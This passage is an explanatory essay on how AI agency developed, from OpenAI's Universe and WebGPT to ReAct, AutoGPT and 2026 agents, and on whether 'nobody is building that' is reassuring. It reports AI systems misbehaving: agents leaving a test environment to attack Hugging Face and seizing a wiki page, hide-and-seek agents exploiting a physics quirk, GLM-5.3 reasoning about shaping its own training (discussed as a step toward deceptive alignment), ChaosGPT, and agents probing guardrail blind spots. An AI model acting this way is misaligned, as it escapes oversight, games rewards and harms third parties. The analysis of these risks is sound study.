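OpenAI had moved on from Universe by 2018. Andrej Karpathy, who worked on its browser tasks, said in a 2025 interview that the project had come too early, because agents first needed the kind of knowledge that language models get from text. Jack Clark, then at OpenAI, had drawn the opposite lesson when Universe came out. In *Issue 19* of his newsletter Import AI, Clark (2016) wrote that AI's next "strategic battleground" would be environments and computation, rather than fixed collections of data. Fixed collections of text turned out to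 matter far more over the next few years. Environments did become a battleground later, after language models had given agents a better starting point than random clicking.

### What text prediction supplied

It isn't obvious why training a model to predict text should help anyone build an agent. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, offers an explanation:

1. People write in order to achieve something, and what they write depends on what they believe.
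2. Their goals and beliefs therefore leave traces in the text.
3. A model that can infer from the start of a document what its writer believes and wants will predict the rest of it better.
4. Training rewards better prediction, so a model may learn to make these inferences even though nobody has labelled the text with the writers' goals.

A model that works this way in effect computes

p(next words | text so far) = Σ p(writer | text so far) × p(next words | writer)

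where the sum runs over the kinds of writer who might have produced the text.

Andreas, a computer scientist at MIT, tested this on an artificial encyclopaedia. A third of its authors believed one set of statements, a third believed another set, and a third believed everything in both, including the contradictions. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 articles, each made up of ten statements by a single author, with no author labels.

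Suppose the two camps share no beliefs, and an author who believes everything draws equally on both. If an article opens with a statement from the first camp, the odds are 2 to 1 that its author belongs to that camp rather than believing everything. If the first five statements all come from that camp, the odds are 32 to 1. After five statements, Andreas could identify the author's type from the network's internal state with 98% accuracy, about the best anyone could do under these assumptions. When he set that internal state to the average for the first camp, the network produced that camp's statements 89% of the time.

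Real language models show traces of the same thing. The researchers who found OpenAI's sentiment unit in 2017 could make the network write favourable or hostile reviews by setting that unit high or low. In another experiment that Andreas describes, researchers edited a model's internal representation of a beaker to show it as empty, and the model then never wrote an instruction to pour it out. A third experiment used questions that people often get wrong. The model answered about 38% of them truthfully with an ordinary prompt, 58% when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith", and fewer than 20% when the prompt was full of conspiracy theories.

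None of this makes a language model an agent. The encyclopaedia network belonged to neither camp, and its articles contradicted one another. A larger model may likewise represent what a swindler or a tax adviser would do next without pursuing either person's aims. Andreas also warned that the experiments covered only limited aspects of belief and desire, and that the models still made blatant mistakes. One model wrote that somebody had never eaten grilled cheese before their mother died, and then that she always used to make it for them.

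Andreas thought these models could be a starting point for agents, but that they lacked long-term memory, planning, and continuous perception and control, and that some of these would require new kinds of model. He seems to have been right about the starting point and too pessimistic about the rest, at least for work on a computer. Leading agents still use transformers. Scaffolds store the agents' notes, and developers train the models to plan by writing out their reasoning. Andreas had considered written reasoning too, but worried that it would fill the few thousand tokens that models could then take in at once. Developers have since greatly increased that limit.

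Of the four parts of the history, this one most supports the idea that agency emerged without anyone aiming at it. OpenAI wanted GPT-3 to be good at language in general, and the model learned something about how people pursue goals because that helps predict what they write. Carlsmith warned in 2021 that planning might arise as a by-product of predicting text, but he wasn't trying to bring it about.

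### From text predictor to agent

OpenAI's WebGPT was an early and well-documented attempt to make a language model take actions. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) gave GPT-3 a text-only web browser and trained it to answer questions. At each step, the model received a written summary of its current state, including the question and part of the current page, and then had to issue a command, such as searching Bing, following a link, scrolling or saving a quotation. In the tests, it could take up to 100 actions before writing its answer.

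Nakano and colleagues wrote that GPT-3 could not have used the browser as it was, because it didn't know the format of the commands. It could already read pages and compose answers, skills it had picked up in pretraining. OpenAI supplied the rest in three steps:

1. People used the browser to answer questions, and the model learned to copy about 6,000 of these sessions.
2. People compared pairs of the model's answers about 21,500 times, and OpenAI used most of these comparisons to train a second model to predict which answer they would prefer.
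3. The first model produced 64 answers to each question, and the second model picked the best.

Judges preferred the system's answers 56% of the time over those of the people who had given the demonstrations, and 69% of the time over the most popular answer on Reddit. An earlier system had beaten the Reddit answers only 23% of the time. Picking the best of 64 answers helped much more than reinforcement learning did. Compared with answers from the model that had only copied people, judges preferred the selected answers 68% of the time and the reinforcement learning model's answers 58% of the time.

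A few thousand demonstrations were enough to train WebGPT because the model could already read, whereas OpenAI had described tens of millions of random attempts as standard in 2016. WebGPT's browser was also much simpler than a real one.

Less than a year later, *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), from Princeton and Google, showed that even this much training wasn't always necessary. The researchers left Google's PaLM model unchanged and put one to six worked examples in its prompt, each alternating between thoughts, actions and observations. In a game, a model told to put a clean plate on a table might write that plates are usually in cupboards, give the command to open one, read what the game reports is inside, and then write another thought.

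On ALFWorld, a text-based household game, ReAct's success rate was 34 percentage points higher than that of systems trained by imitation or reinforcement learning. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, it was ten points higher. The competing systems had trained on 1,000 to 100,000 examples of the tasks.

ReAct did less well on questions that required facts from several Wikipedia pages. It got 27.4% exactly right, while the same model got 29.4% by reasoning without looking anything up. Combining the two methods raised the score to 35.1%, but a system trained for the task scored 67.5%. Looking things up did stop the model from inventing facts. In the samples that the researchers checked by hand, invented facts accounted for 56% of the failures when the model only reasoned and none when it used ReAct. ReAct failed most often because of poor reasoning, which included repeating the same thought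 and action.

It is also unclear how much planning the model was doing. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) traces the gains on tasks such as ALFWorld mainly to worked examples that closely resembled the test problems, not to alternating between thought and action. Even replacing words with synonyms could worsen the model's performance. If this is right, ReAct is weak evidence that a language model of 2022 could plan for itself, though it still shows that people could get one to act by changing only its prompt.

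On 30 March 2023, two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, the game developer Toran Bruce Richards published AutoGPT, a free program that took the idea further. The user gave it a few goals. The program prompted GPT-4 for a plan and a next command, carried out the command, saved the result and prompted GPT-4 again. The user could approve each step or let the program run unattended. AutoGPT became one of the most popular projects on GitHub within weeks, though it often got stuck repeating the same steps and rarely finished ambitious tasks.

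Small mistakes add up over a long task just as they do over a long answer, which is one reason AutoGPT disappointed people. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time and can't recover from mistakes will complete a 100-step task about 0.6% of the time. If it gets each step right 99.5% of the time, it will complete the task about 61% of the time. Real agents can notice and correct some of their mistakes, and developers can train that skill too.

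From 2024, the leading laboratories put much more effort into this kind of reliability. OpenAI followed its reasoning models with the web-browsing agent Operator in early 2025, and then set itself the goal of building an AI research intern. Chinese developers were just as open about their aims. *GLM-5* (2026), which describes a model from Z.ai, is subtitled "from Vibe Coding to Agentic Engineering" and presents new training methods "designed to enhance the quality of autonomous decision-making".

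One of those methods reduces the time machines sit idle during training. Suppose eight copies of an agent attempt tasks at the same time, and seven finish in ten minutes while one takes two hours. If training waits for the slowest, the machines do useful work only about 20% of the time. Z.ai had some machines keep generating attempts while others trained on the finished ones. For GLM-5.3, the company applied the previous version's training recipe to a larger and more varied set of simulated workspaces, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The model's coding and agentic abilities improved, and Z.ai delayed releasing its weights, the internal numbers that would let anyone run it, because of the cybersecurity risk.

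In February 2026 METR, a research group that measures AI capabilities, estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 could complete half of software tasks that would take a skilled person about 14.5 hours. The estimate was very uncertain, ranging from six to 98 hours, because METR had few tasks that long. Agents did worse on real work inside OpenAI, where in October they still failed or needed help on most tasks of four to eight hours. The two results come from different models and different kinds of task, so they don't show a decline.

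Clark's environments had become important after all. Developers found out why agents failed, built environments for them to practise in and rewarded success, so this part of the history looks like ordinary engineering.

### Conduct that nobody asked for

An agent that people built on purpose may still do things they didn't intend. Russell's subgoal argument gives one reason, which applies even if the agent has exactly the objective its designers chose. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues asked what would happen if training gave the agent a different objective.

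Hubinger and colleagues call a system an *optimiser* if it searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. The training process is an optimiser, because it searches for neural network settings that perform well. The network itself usually isn't. A network that labels photographs doesn't search for ways to do so, just as a bottle cap keeps water in a bottle without searching for ways to do it. But if planning helps with a task, training might produce a network that plans. They call such a network a *mesa-optimiser*, from a Greek word they give as the opposite of "meta".

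Programmers choose what training rewards, but they don't directly choose what the network's own planning aims at. Suppose an agent earns 1 for reaching a door in a maze and 0 otherwise, and in training every door happens to be red and nothing else is. An agent that aims for doors and one that aims for red things will earn the same reward, so training doesn't favour either one. If they are later put in a maze with blue doors and red boxes, the first will go to the doors, while the second will still navigate well but go to the boxes, which nobody wanted.

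Evolution is a loose analogy. It favoured people who passed on their genes, but they developed goals of their own, which sometimes lead them not to have children. Hubinger and colleagues presented this only as an illustration, and wrote that the conditions under which training would produce an optimiser were very poorly understood. Their theory is also hard to test, because they define an optimiser by what happens inside a system, and two systems can behave alike for different reasons.

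OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment, published three months later, produced unplanned behaviour. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, put two teams in a simulated space with walls, boxes and ramps. Hiders earned 1 point when no seeker could see any of them and lost 1 otherwise, and seekers got the reverse. The seekers couldn't move for the first 40% of each game, which gave the hiders time to prepare. Agents could push objects and lock them in place, but earned no points for doing so.

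| Games played | Team | New behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | Both | Seekers chase and hiders run away |
| About 25 million | Hiders | Build shelters from boxes and lock them in place |
| About 100 million | Seekers | Use ramps to get over the walls |
| About 110 million | Hiders | Move the ramps out of reach and lock them |
| About 380 million | Seekers | Climb onto a box from a locked ramp and ride it to the shelter |
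| Later | Hiders | Lock all the boxes before building |

Baker and colleagues had expected ramp locking to be the last stage, and the two stages that followed surprised them. Box riding worked because a quirk in the simulation let agents push themselves along even when they weren't touching the ground. If an agent held on to the box underneath it, the box moved too.

OpenAI set up the hide-and-seek competition hoping that each team's success would give the other a new problem to solve, and that useful skills would follow. The researchers didn't choose ramp use or box riding specifically, but they did choose a method that tends to produce such skills. The skills were less general than they looked. Experience of hide-and-seek helped the agents only slightly on several separate tests of memory and building.

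The experiment doesn't confirm Hubinger's theory either. The agents found unplanned ways to earn the reward OpenAI had given them, and nothing suggests they had acquired a different goal.

A finding from October 2026 comes closer to what the theory describes. While running standard tests on GLM-5.3, researchers at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, noticed that the model's written reasoning occasionally considered how its actions might affect later training (Højmark and Newman, 2026, *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*). For example, it might reason that if it misbehaved now, training could reinforce the behaviour and make it more common in future. The researchers hadn't tried to prompt such reasoning, and the tests didn't mention training or future models.

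In Apollo's examples, GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting goals that it thought its developers wanted. A model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to behave well during training so that training would not change them. Hubinger and colleagues called this strategy *deceptive alignment* in 2019. Apollo has therefore found an ability that the strategy requires, but not the strategy itself. The word "occasionally" also leaves unclear how common the reasoning is, and a model's written reasoning is an imperfect guide to what determines its actions.

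Apollo's best guess, according to Højmark and Newman, is that the reasoning came from reinforcement learning. A model that works out what the scoring system rewards will often score higher, and it can then fairly easily start to think about what the score will be used for. OpenAI has seen related behaviour in its own models. By the end of reinforcement learning meant to improve capabilities, their reasoning about tests and rewards was in some cases so elaborate that it was hard to tell whether a model thought it was being tested.

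AI agents have also behaved in unwanted ways outside laboratories. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents left a test environment and attacked the company Hugging Face. Experts interviewed for *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) disagreed about whether "rogue" was the right word for agents that were still pursuing their assigned task. Kahn mentions a separate incident, which OpenAI had not disclosed, in which a group of its agents took over a page on a German wiki.

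### How much of this emerged?

Agentic behaviour, as defined here, requires a system to carry out actions, and language models began to do that when people set them up to. If nobody after 2020 had wanted an agent, GPT-3 would still have learned something about people's goals from predicting text. But it wouldn't have browsed the web, because nobody would have connected it to a browser or fed the results of its commands back to it.

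Carrying out that decision took very little work, however. IBM spent eight years turning a university chess program into one that could beat Kasparov, whereas ReAct needed a handful of examples and one programmer could write AutoGPT. Somebody had to aim at an agent, as Pinker and Drexler supposed, but the effort was too small to show up in the budgets and hiring that usually reveal such projects. Making agents reliable, by contrast, took years of training, many practice environments and a lot of money, and the companies doing it talked about it constantly.

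Agentic behaviour therefore counts as a stated goal that arrived, which raises coverage. By the end of 2016, OpenAI had announced both a language agent and an agent that could use any computer program. But a forecaster who followed Universe would have been badly misled about how agents would be built. By 2018 the project that most resembled today's agents had stalled, while the work that made them possible looked like research on predicting the next word. Incentives are a fairly good predictor here too. Gwern had argued in 2016 that customers would pay for agents whatever researchers preferred, and the laboratories with the best text predictors soon turned them into agents.

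Box riding and GLM-5.3's reasoning, which are sometimes cited as proof that agency emerges by itself, both come from systems that developers had trained to pursue rewards over many steps. They show that developers don't fully choose how an agent will behave, which is a serious problem but doesn't prove that agency emerges without being a goal of development. Proving that would require persistent, goal-directed action in a model that nobody had trained or prompted to act, which Andreas's evidence doesn't show.

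### Could developers leave agency out?

If turning a model into an agent is a choice, developers could choose not to do it. The most developed proposal for avoiding it comes from Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, and his colleagues in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). They would build a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts the world but has no goals. Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, in June 2025 to work on the idea.

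The system would have two parts. One proposes theories that might explain the available data and estimates how probable each one is. The other answers questions by averaging over the theories:

p(answer | question, data) = Σ p(theory | data) × p(answer | question, theory)

This has the same form as the calculation in Andreas's account, but it treats human writing differently. Suppose a minister writes in a speech that crime has fallen. An ordinary language model learns to continue the speech as the minister would. A Scientist AI would treat the speech as an observation to explain, perhaps by a real fall in crime or by an upcoming election. If asked whether crime has fallen, it should give a probability, regardless of what the minister wants people to believe. The design is meant to keep what pretraining teaches about people's goals without producing a system that adopts or imitates them.

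Bengio and his colleagues suggest using such a system for scientific research and as a guardrail on agents. Before an agent acts, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action will cause serious harm, and block the action if the probability exceeds a threshold. They expect its answers to move closer to the correct probabilities as it gets more computing power, whereas a more powerful agent may get better at exploiting flaws in its objective.

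A simple objection is that users could turn a question-answering system into an agent themselves by asking which action is most likely to achieve their goal, carrying it out, reporting the result and asking again. AutoGPT was little more than a program that did this with GPT-4. A developer could train the system to refuse such questions or restrict access to it, but safety would then depend on those controls as well as on the system's design.

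Another objection, which Gwern made to tool AI, is that customers will pay more to have the whole job done. The guardrail is partly a response to this, since it is meant for a world in which other people keep building agents. But it would have to be very reliable. If it missed 1% of harmful actions and an agent attempted 100, the chance that at least one got through would be about 63% (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), assuming independent misses. An agent that searched for the guardrail's blind spots could raise that chance.

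It is also uncertain whether training a system to make accurate predictions would prevent it from developing goals. Hubinger and colleagues thought optimisation could in principle arise in any sufficiently flexible learning system, not only one trained by reinforcement learning. Bengio and colleagues reply that their training objective has a single correct answer to each question and gives no reward for influencing the world, so a system that distorted its answers to influence events would score worse. This is a good argument about a perfectly trained system, but a real network will only approximate the correct probabilities, and its users would need some way to check that its errors aren't all biased in the same direction.

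Science also involves choosing experiments. Like Karnofsky's tools, a Scientist AI could recommend an experiment and leave the decision to people, but the work would then move at their speed. The 2025 paper is a research plan and includes no system that could compete with the leading agents, so it can't show how much slower that would be.

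## Is "nobody is building that" a good reason for reassurance?

Bengio and his colleagues want developers to leave agency out on purpose. A more relaxed view is that no special effort is necessary, because nobody is trying to build a dangerous kind of AI in the first place. For any worrying capability X, this reassurance argument has four premises:

1. Nobody is aiming at X.
2. We would know if somebody were.
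3. This will stay so.
4. X does not arrive unless somebody aims at it.

The conclusion would follow even without the claim that we would know if someone were building X, but then nobody could be confident that no one is building it today. The other three claims must all be true. If each is 90% likely given the ones before it, the argument supports only 73% confidence that X won't arrive (0.9³). If any of the three is false, X may still never arrive, but the argument no longer gives a reason to think so.

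### What a Stanford panel said in 2016

Every five years, Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) asks a panel of experts to assess the field. Seventeen people from universities, companies, law and policy wrote its first report, *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016). They described what they expected in a typical North American city by 2030, so we can check many of their predictions.

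The panel found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind". It wrote that nobody had developed machines with "self-sustaining long-term goals and intent", or was likely to in the near future. It added that each application of AI required years of research and "a careful, unique construction". This last claim is close to the premise that a capability arrives only if somebody aims at it, so if every new ability takes years of its own work, a dangerous one can't arrive unnoticed.

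Two years later, the study's chairs defended this view in *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence* (Grosz and Stone, 2018). They wrote that people are tempted to think an AI that can help drive a car should also be able to fold laundry, although the two jobs need very different algorithms. A general-purpose AI that could make any device more intelligent, they wrote, "remains science fiction".

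| Expectation in 2016 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| No machines with self-sustaining long-term goals in the near future | Agents work for hours towards goals that people give them, but nobody has clearly shown one with lasting goals of its own |
| Each application needs years of research and its own construction | Wrong for work with text and computer code, still largely right for robots |
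| Self-driving cars will soon be commonplace | People can hail driverless taxis in some cities, but human drivers still drive nearly all cars |
| Drones will deliver online purchases | Companies offer this in a few places |
| Home robots will do only narrowly defined jobs | Still right |
| Flying quadcopters won't be a common way to travel by 2030 | Still right |

The panel's statement about long-term goals has held up quite well, partly because it describes such an extreme machine. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 had no self-sustaining goals and were still pursuing the task OpenAI had given them. The panel's assurance could therefore be true without ruling out alarming behavior of this kind.

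The claim about what was being built failed much sooner. By February 2019, less than two and a half years after the report, GPT-2 was doing several tasks without special training. Michael Wooldridge, who chaired the study's third panel, said that since 2021 general-purpose AI had gone from "a point of speculation to an everyday reality" (Constantin, *Stanford AI100 report*, 2026). According to Smith's *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (2026), the panel's main conclusions include that risks once seen as pure science fiction are now emerging, and that AI is transforming the creative industries, mathematics and software development, which people had believed were beyond its reach.

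The 2016 panel was too optimistic about self-driving cars. It cited a forecast that people would widely adopt them by 2020, and expected traffic jams and parking problems to become obsolete. The panel had some reason for optimism, since Google's cars had driven more than 1.5 million miles and, as it pointed out, few people in 2000 had predicted that mainstream companies would be deploying such cars by 2015. Experts seem to have overcorrected for their earlier caution.

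In 2016 large companies were spending heavily and openly on driverless cars, while most projects aimed at general AI were small. Driverless cars then came more slowly than the panel expected, and general-purpose AI came faster. A forecaster who judged only by how many people were working on each would have expected driverless cars too early and general-purpose AI too late.

### Was anybody aiming, and could outsiders tell?

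The panel said that none of the approaches it had considered suggested that general AI currently existed, which isn't quite the same as saying that nobody was aiming at it. Anyone who took the report to mean that nobody serious was trying was wrong at the time. DeepMind had set out in 2010 to "solve intelligence", and OpenAI had published its goals, including a single agent for many games, three months before the report came out.

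Secrecy was therefore not the problem. Grosz and Stone explain that the panel gave little weight to views it considered too optimistic or pessimistic, because it wanted a balanced and sober assessment. People who said they were building general AI were probably among the optimists, so the panel could have heard their views and still discounted them.

AAAI (2025), a report from the field's main scientific society, traces this kind of caution to several AI "winters", periods when the field lost support after promising too much. Even many machine learning researchers avoided the phrase "artificial intelligence", and the AI community "learned to be careful and avoid speculating about the future". That was reasonable after so many missed goals, but researchers who have learned to discount ambitious announcements will tend to say that nobody serious is pursuing an ambitious aim, even when somebody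 is.

Andrew Ng, an AI researcher, compared worrying about superintelligent AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Russell objected that the comparison works partly because nobody is likely to try to move billions of people to Mars, whereas people were already putting enormous resources into more capable AI. He thought a better comparison was a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what anyone would breathe, drink or eat there. By May 2023 the aim was explicit, and *Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) says that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic "have the stated goal" of building AGI.

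Not every project is so open. How much comfort we can take from silence depends on how likely we would be to notice a project if it existed. Suppose there is a 30% chance that somebody is working on X, and call the chance that outsiders would notice *d*. If they have noticed nothing, the chance that somebody is working on it falls to

0.3 × (1 − d) / (0.3 × (1 − d) + 0.7)

If *d* is 95%, the chance that somebody is building X is about 2%, and the silence is very reassuring. If *d* is 50%, the chance is about 18%, which is still substantial.

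A project that needs a new supercomputer and hundreds of staff has a high *d*, while one that a single programmer could write, like AutoGPT, has a *d* close to zero until its author publishes it. Even projects that aren't secret can go unnoticed. The 2017 survey of AGI projects missed more than a third of those then active.

Vague terms also make projects harder to notice. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) argue in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* that people use "AGI" as though they agreed on its meaning when they don't. A laboratory can therefore sincerely say it isn't building AGI while building something others would call AGI.

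### How long assurances last

Even if nobody is trying to build a capability today, somebody may start later. In September 2023, Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who was then running the chatbot start-up Inflection, gave an unusually clear assurance about what his company was not building. He told the 80,000 Hours podcast that two capabilities should give people pause: autonomy, in which models set their own goals and use tools without human oversight, and *recursive self-improvement*, in which models update their own code and retrain themselves. He said Inflection was working on neither, and added, "we're not trying to build a superintelligence".

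This is about as good as an assurance gets, since it is specific, dated and from the person in charge. But it covers only one company. Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, pointed out in the same conversation that quite a lot of people seemed to be trying to turn models into autonomous agents.

Suleyman's own plans were also closer to autonomy than they sounded. That same month, OODA Loop (2023) carried a journalist's account of a conversation in which he predicted that the next phase of AI would be bots that carry out tasks by calling on other software and people. The two statements are compatible, because a bot can carry out a task without choosing its own goals. But building such a bot involves much of the work needed to build a more independent one.

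In March 2024 Microsoft, which had never given that assurance, hired Suleyman and most of Inflection's staff. In November 2025 Suleyman announced a Microsoft team that would build what he called "humanist superintelligence", meaning very advanced AI that stays under human control. A month later he told Bloomberg (2025) that a Microsoft agent that shops for its users could buy the wrong thing, but that the user could intervene. He would probably emphasize the words "humanist" and "intervene", and say that he has never supported uncontrolled machines. Even so, he was now leading a team that was trying to build a superintelligence, which he had not been trying to do before.

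Others had announced this aim before him. Altman wrote in January 2025 that OpenAI was beginning to aim beyond AGI at superintelligence. That summer Meta, where LeCun then worked, set up a group called Meta Superintelligence Labs. In 2015, Pinker had doubted that anyone would ever be motivated to build a machine like the human mind.

Self-improvement has followed a similar course. The mathematician I. J. Good suggested in 1965 that a machine able to improve itself might set off an "intelligence explosion". Axios' *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing* (2026) describes interest from start-ups and leading laboratories, including Google DeepMind. Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, said Google was looking into models that keep learning once people are using them. Axios calls this recursive self-improvement, but a model that keeps learning facts about its users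 isn't necessarily getting better at improving itself. The term better fits the work of Recursive Superintelligence, a start-up that has raised $650 million to teach AI to improve its own code, according to *Recursive Superintelligence*, a post by GV, one of its investors.

The assurance that nobody would give AI open access to the internet is harder to trace. People who wrote about AI safety often recommended withholding such access, and the physicist Max Tegmark complained in Time in April 2023 that the industry had already ignored this advice. But it is hard to find a laboratory that ever promised to follow it. The nearest equivalent is a passage in OpenAI's 2021 paper on WebGPT, which judged the risk from web access to be very low because the model could only search and follow existing links, and could not, for example, edit Wikipedia directly.

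That was true of WebGPT, but OpenAI didn't keep the limit for later systems. In March 2023 the company started connecting ChatGPT to other companies' services, some of which could send messages for the user. In 2026 Kahn reported that a group of OpenAI's agents had taken over a page on a German wiki.

| Assurance | Who gave it | What happened later | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model with web access can only search and follow links | OpenAI's WebGPT researchers, December 2021 | OpenAI connects ChatGPT to services that can act for the user, March 2023 | 15 months |
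| Inflection isn't trying to build a superintelligence | Suleyman, September 2023 | Suleyman announces a superintelligence team at Microsoft, November 2025 | 26 months |
| Inflection isn't working on self-improvement | Suleyman, September 2023 | OpenAI announces its goal of an automated AI researcher, October 2025 | 25 months |

These cases are included because things changed, so they don't show how long a typical assurance lasts. None was a promise about the future, and in only one case did the same person later announce the opposite. But even if the people who give the assurance are sincere and keep their word, it is a good reason for reassurance only if everyone else stays away from X too.

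### What researchers say about pursuing general AI

Perhaps most researchers would choose not to build it. In the survey that accompanied the AAAI report, 77% of respondents said they would prioritize systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit over the direct pursuit of AGI, while 23% preferred to pursue AGI directly.

This majority is less reassuring than it seems. If all 475 participants answered the question, 23% would be about 109 people, far more than it takes to start a project. The Decoder reports that 67% of the participants came from universities, and AAAI notes that the leading models are so large and expensive that universities aren't developing them. The survey therefore mostly recorded the wishes of people who couldn't build such a system. Participants also chose which topics to answer questions about, so people with strong opinions may be overrepresented. For example,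 only 31% answered the questions on AI with a physical body.

The choice in the question is also artificial, because a laboratory can say both that it is pursuing AGI and that it will keep the risks acceptable, as OpenAI does.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues go further than the survey and want the whole field to give up AGI as its guiding goal. One of their complaints is the "goal lottery", in which researchers adopt a goal because of money, fashion or luck rather than its scientific or social merit. They give OpenAI's definition of AGI as an example, because it refers to outperforming people at most economically valuable work. They would prefer many specific goals, chosen by a wider range of people. Specific goals would also make it easier for outsiders to check what a laboratory is building. But their paper is evidence that the field has not given up AGI, since they would not need to argue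 against the goal if no one held it.

About 76% of respondents to the AAAI survey thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. They could be right about that even if AGI arrived by another route, such as a new training method. The survey also came before the mathematical results of 2026. The AAAI report gives a reason to be cautious about experts' expectations. It says that five years earlier most AI researchers would have laughed at the idea of guiding a leading AI system's behaviour by choosing sentences in English, which developers now do.

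### Does somebody have to aim at X?

Some capabilities have arrived as by-products of other work, which is strong evidence against the claim that a capability can't arrive unless somebody aims for it. In the invented example where announced goals were five times as likely to arrive, knowing that nobody had announced a capability lowered its chance of arriving only from 18% to 10%.

Russell has challenged the same claim with a different argument, questioning whether AI for a single purpose exists. In the McKinsey interview *Why we need to rethink the purpose of AI*, he describes a group at the telephone company AT&T in the 1990s that wanted to read handwritten digits for the US Postal Service and for banks. The goal was very narrow and boring, but the work led to *convolutional neural networks*, a design later used to detect diseases in medical scans and faults on production lines. He concluded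 that "there isn't a whole lot of evidence that narrow AI actually exists".

AT&T's researchers had produced a general method, but each task still needed its own trained network. A network trained on digits can't read an X-ray, so somebody had to train another one to do that. The old assumption that each capability had to be built separately was therefore still partly right. Language models changed this because the same trained model can do many jobs, including some that nobody had in mind.

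In another case, researchers had aimed at the opposite of X. AAAI mentions a drug-discovery system that could generate highly toxic molecules once somebody flipped a sign in it. As a simplified example, suppose a program scores each molecule as *b* − *t*, where *b* is expected benefit and *t* is expected toxicity, and searches for molecules with high scores. If somebody changes the score to *b* + *t*, the same search will favour toxic molecules. The researchers who tried this in 2022 reported that within six hours their program had proposed 40,000 molecules, including known nerve agents.

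They did aim at poisons, so the premise holds if we take it literally. But all the difficult and expensive work had gone into making medicines safer, and anyone looking for a poison project during those years would have found no evidence of one.

### Where the argument works

"Nobody is building that" is a strong argument when the capability would take dedicated, expensive and visible work, as a computer simulation of a complete human brain would. Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project both ended without coming close to one. Building one would take new ways to measure living brains, enormous computers and hundreds of specialists. A company won't build one by accident while improving a chatbot, because text doesn't contain a map of anyone's neurons. Unless another large project starts, people who worry about copied human minds can reasonably put off worrying for several years, and they would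 probably learn of such a project's funding before it produced a simulation.

"Nobody is building that" is a weak argument if the capability is close to skills that developers already train. Finding serious security flaws in software is one such capability. To repair a flaw, a programmer has to find it, understand how it works and often show that an attacker could use it, and an attacker has to do most of the same things. According to Constantin, the third AI100 panel reported that AI systems had found serious flaws in code. A company could truthfully say that it has no plans to build a hacking tool and still produce most of one by training a model to program better.

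Commercial incentives also make "nobody is building that" less reassuring. Self-improving AI would let a laboratory do more research with the same staff, so it is valuable even to a company with no interest in an intelligence explosion. Scientific American reports that the runaway systems Good described haven't arrived, but that coding agents such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code can work on software alone for an hour or more. Customers pay for these agents, and laboratories can use them on their own code. If one company stops at coding agents, its competitors have a strong reason to continue.

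Some capabilities need only one willing builder. Suppose 40 groups are able to build X, and each has an independent 5% chance of deciding to do so in a given year. The chance that at least one decides to build it that year is about 87% (1 − 0.95⁴⁰). In April 2023, within days of AutoGPT's release, an anonymous user set up a copy called ChaosGPT and gave it the goal of destroying humanity. The user didn't need to find a company willing to build a malevolent machine. ChaosGPT searched the web for powerful weapons and posted threats on Twitter, but it wasn't capable enough to do serious damage.

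Published models make it easier for one builder to act. Wiblin suggested to Suleyman that anyone with a model's weights could trivially remove the training that makes it refuse to help with crimes. Suleyman thought this would be pretty hard and take significant expertise. Even if he was right, one expert group could do the work and publish the result.

### When a laboratory says it will build X

If a laboratory announces that it is building X, people can no longer say that nobody is building it. But the announcement doesn't mean that X will arrive, from that laboratory or any other.

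Suleyman gave an example of this in the same interview. He said that within 18 months Inflection would train models 100 times larger than the best of the day. The company had raised more than a billion dollars, was building one of the world's largest supercomputers, and had experienced staff and a method that was known to work. Six months later most of its staff had left for Microsoft, and Inflection turned to selling AI services to businesses. Computing power hadn't run out and the method hadn't failed, but without those staff Inflection never released a model of that kind.

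Recursive Superintelligence's $650 million should affect a forecast in the same limited way. It shows investors think self-improving AI is worth a large bet, and it will pay for a serious attempt. But as an investor, GV has a financial interest in the company's success, and venture capitalists expect many investments to fail. OpenAI's research-intern target is better evidence about the near future, because OpenAI already had agents that it needed to improve.

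Readers can therefore treat an announced goal as a reason to prepare for the capability without expecting it on schedule. Preparing for something that never comes usually does less harm than being unprepared for something dangerous. Russell makes this point with the example of an asteroid that astronomers expect to hit the Earth in 2069. People wouldn't wait until 2068 to start work on a defence, because they can't know how long the work will take.

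### Purpose and capability in law

Legislators have to decide whether to regulate what a developer intends or what a system can do. The European Commission mostly chose intention when it proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021. The draft's rules for a system depended largely on its "intended purpose", the use its provider had in mind, as shown by its instructions, advertising and technical documents. The strictest rules short of a ban applied to listed purposes such as choosing between job applicants, marking exams and deciding who can borrow money.

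This approach covers simple systems that can do serious harm. A program that ranks job applicants may have very limited abilities but still shut people out of work unfairly. Regulators can use the company's own sales material to show what the program is for, without measuring how intelligent it is. The draft also covered some changes of purpose. A business that gave a harmless system a high-risk purpose would take on the same responsibilities as an original provider.

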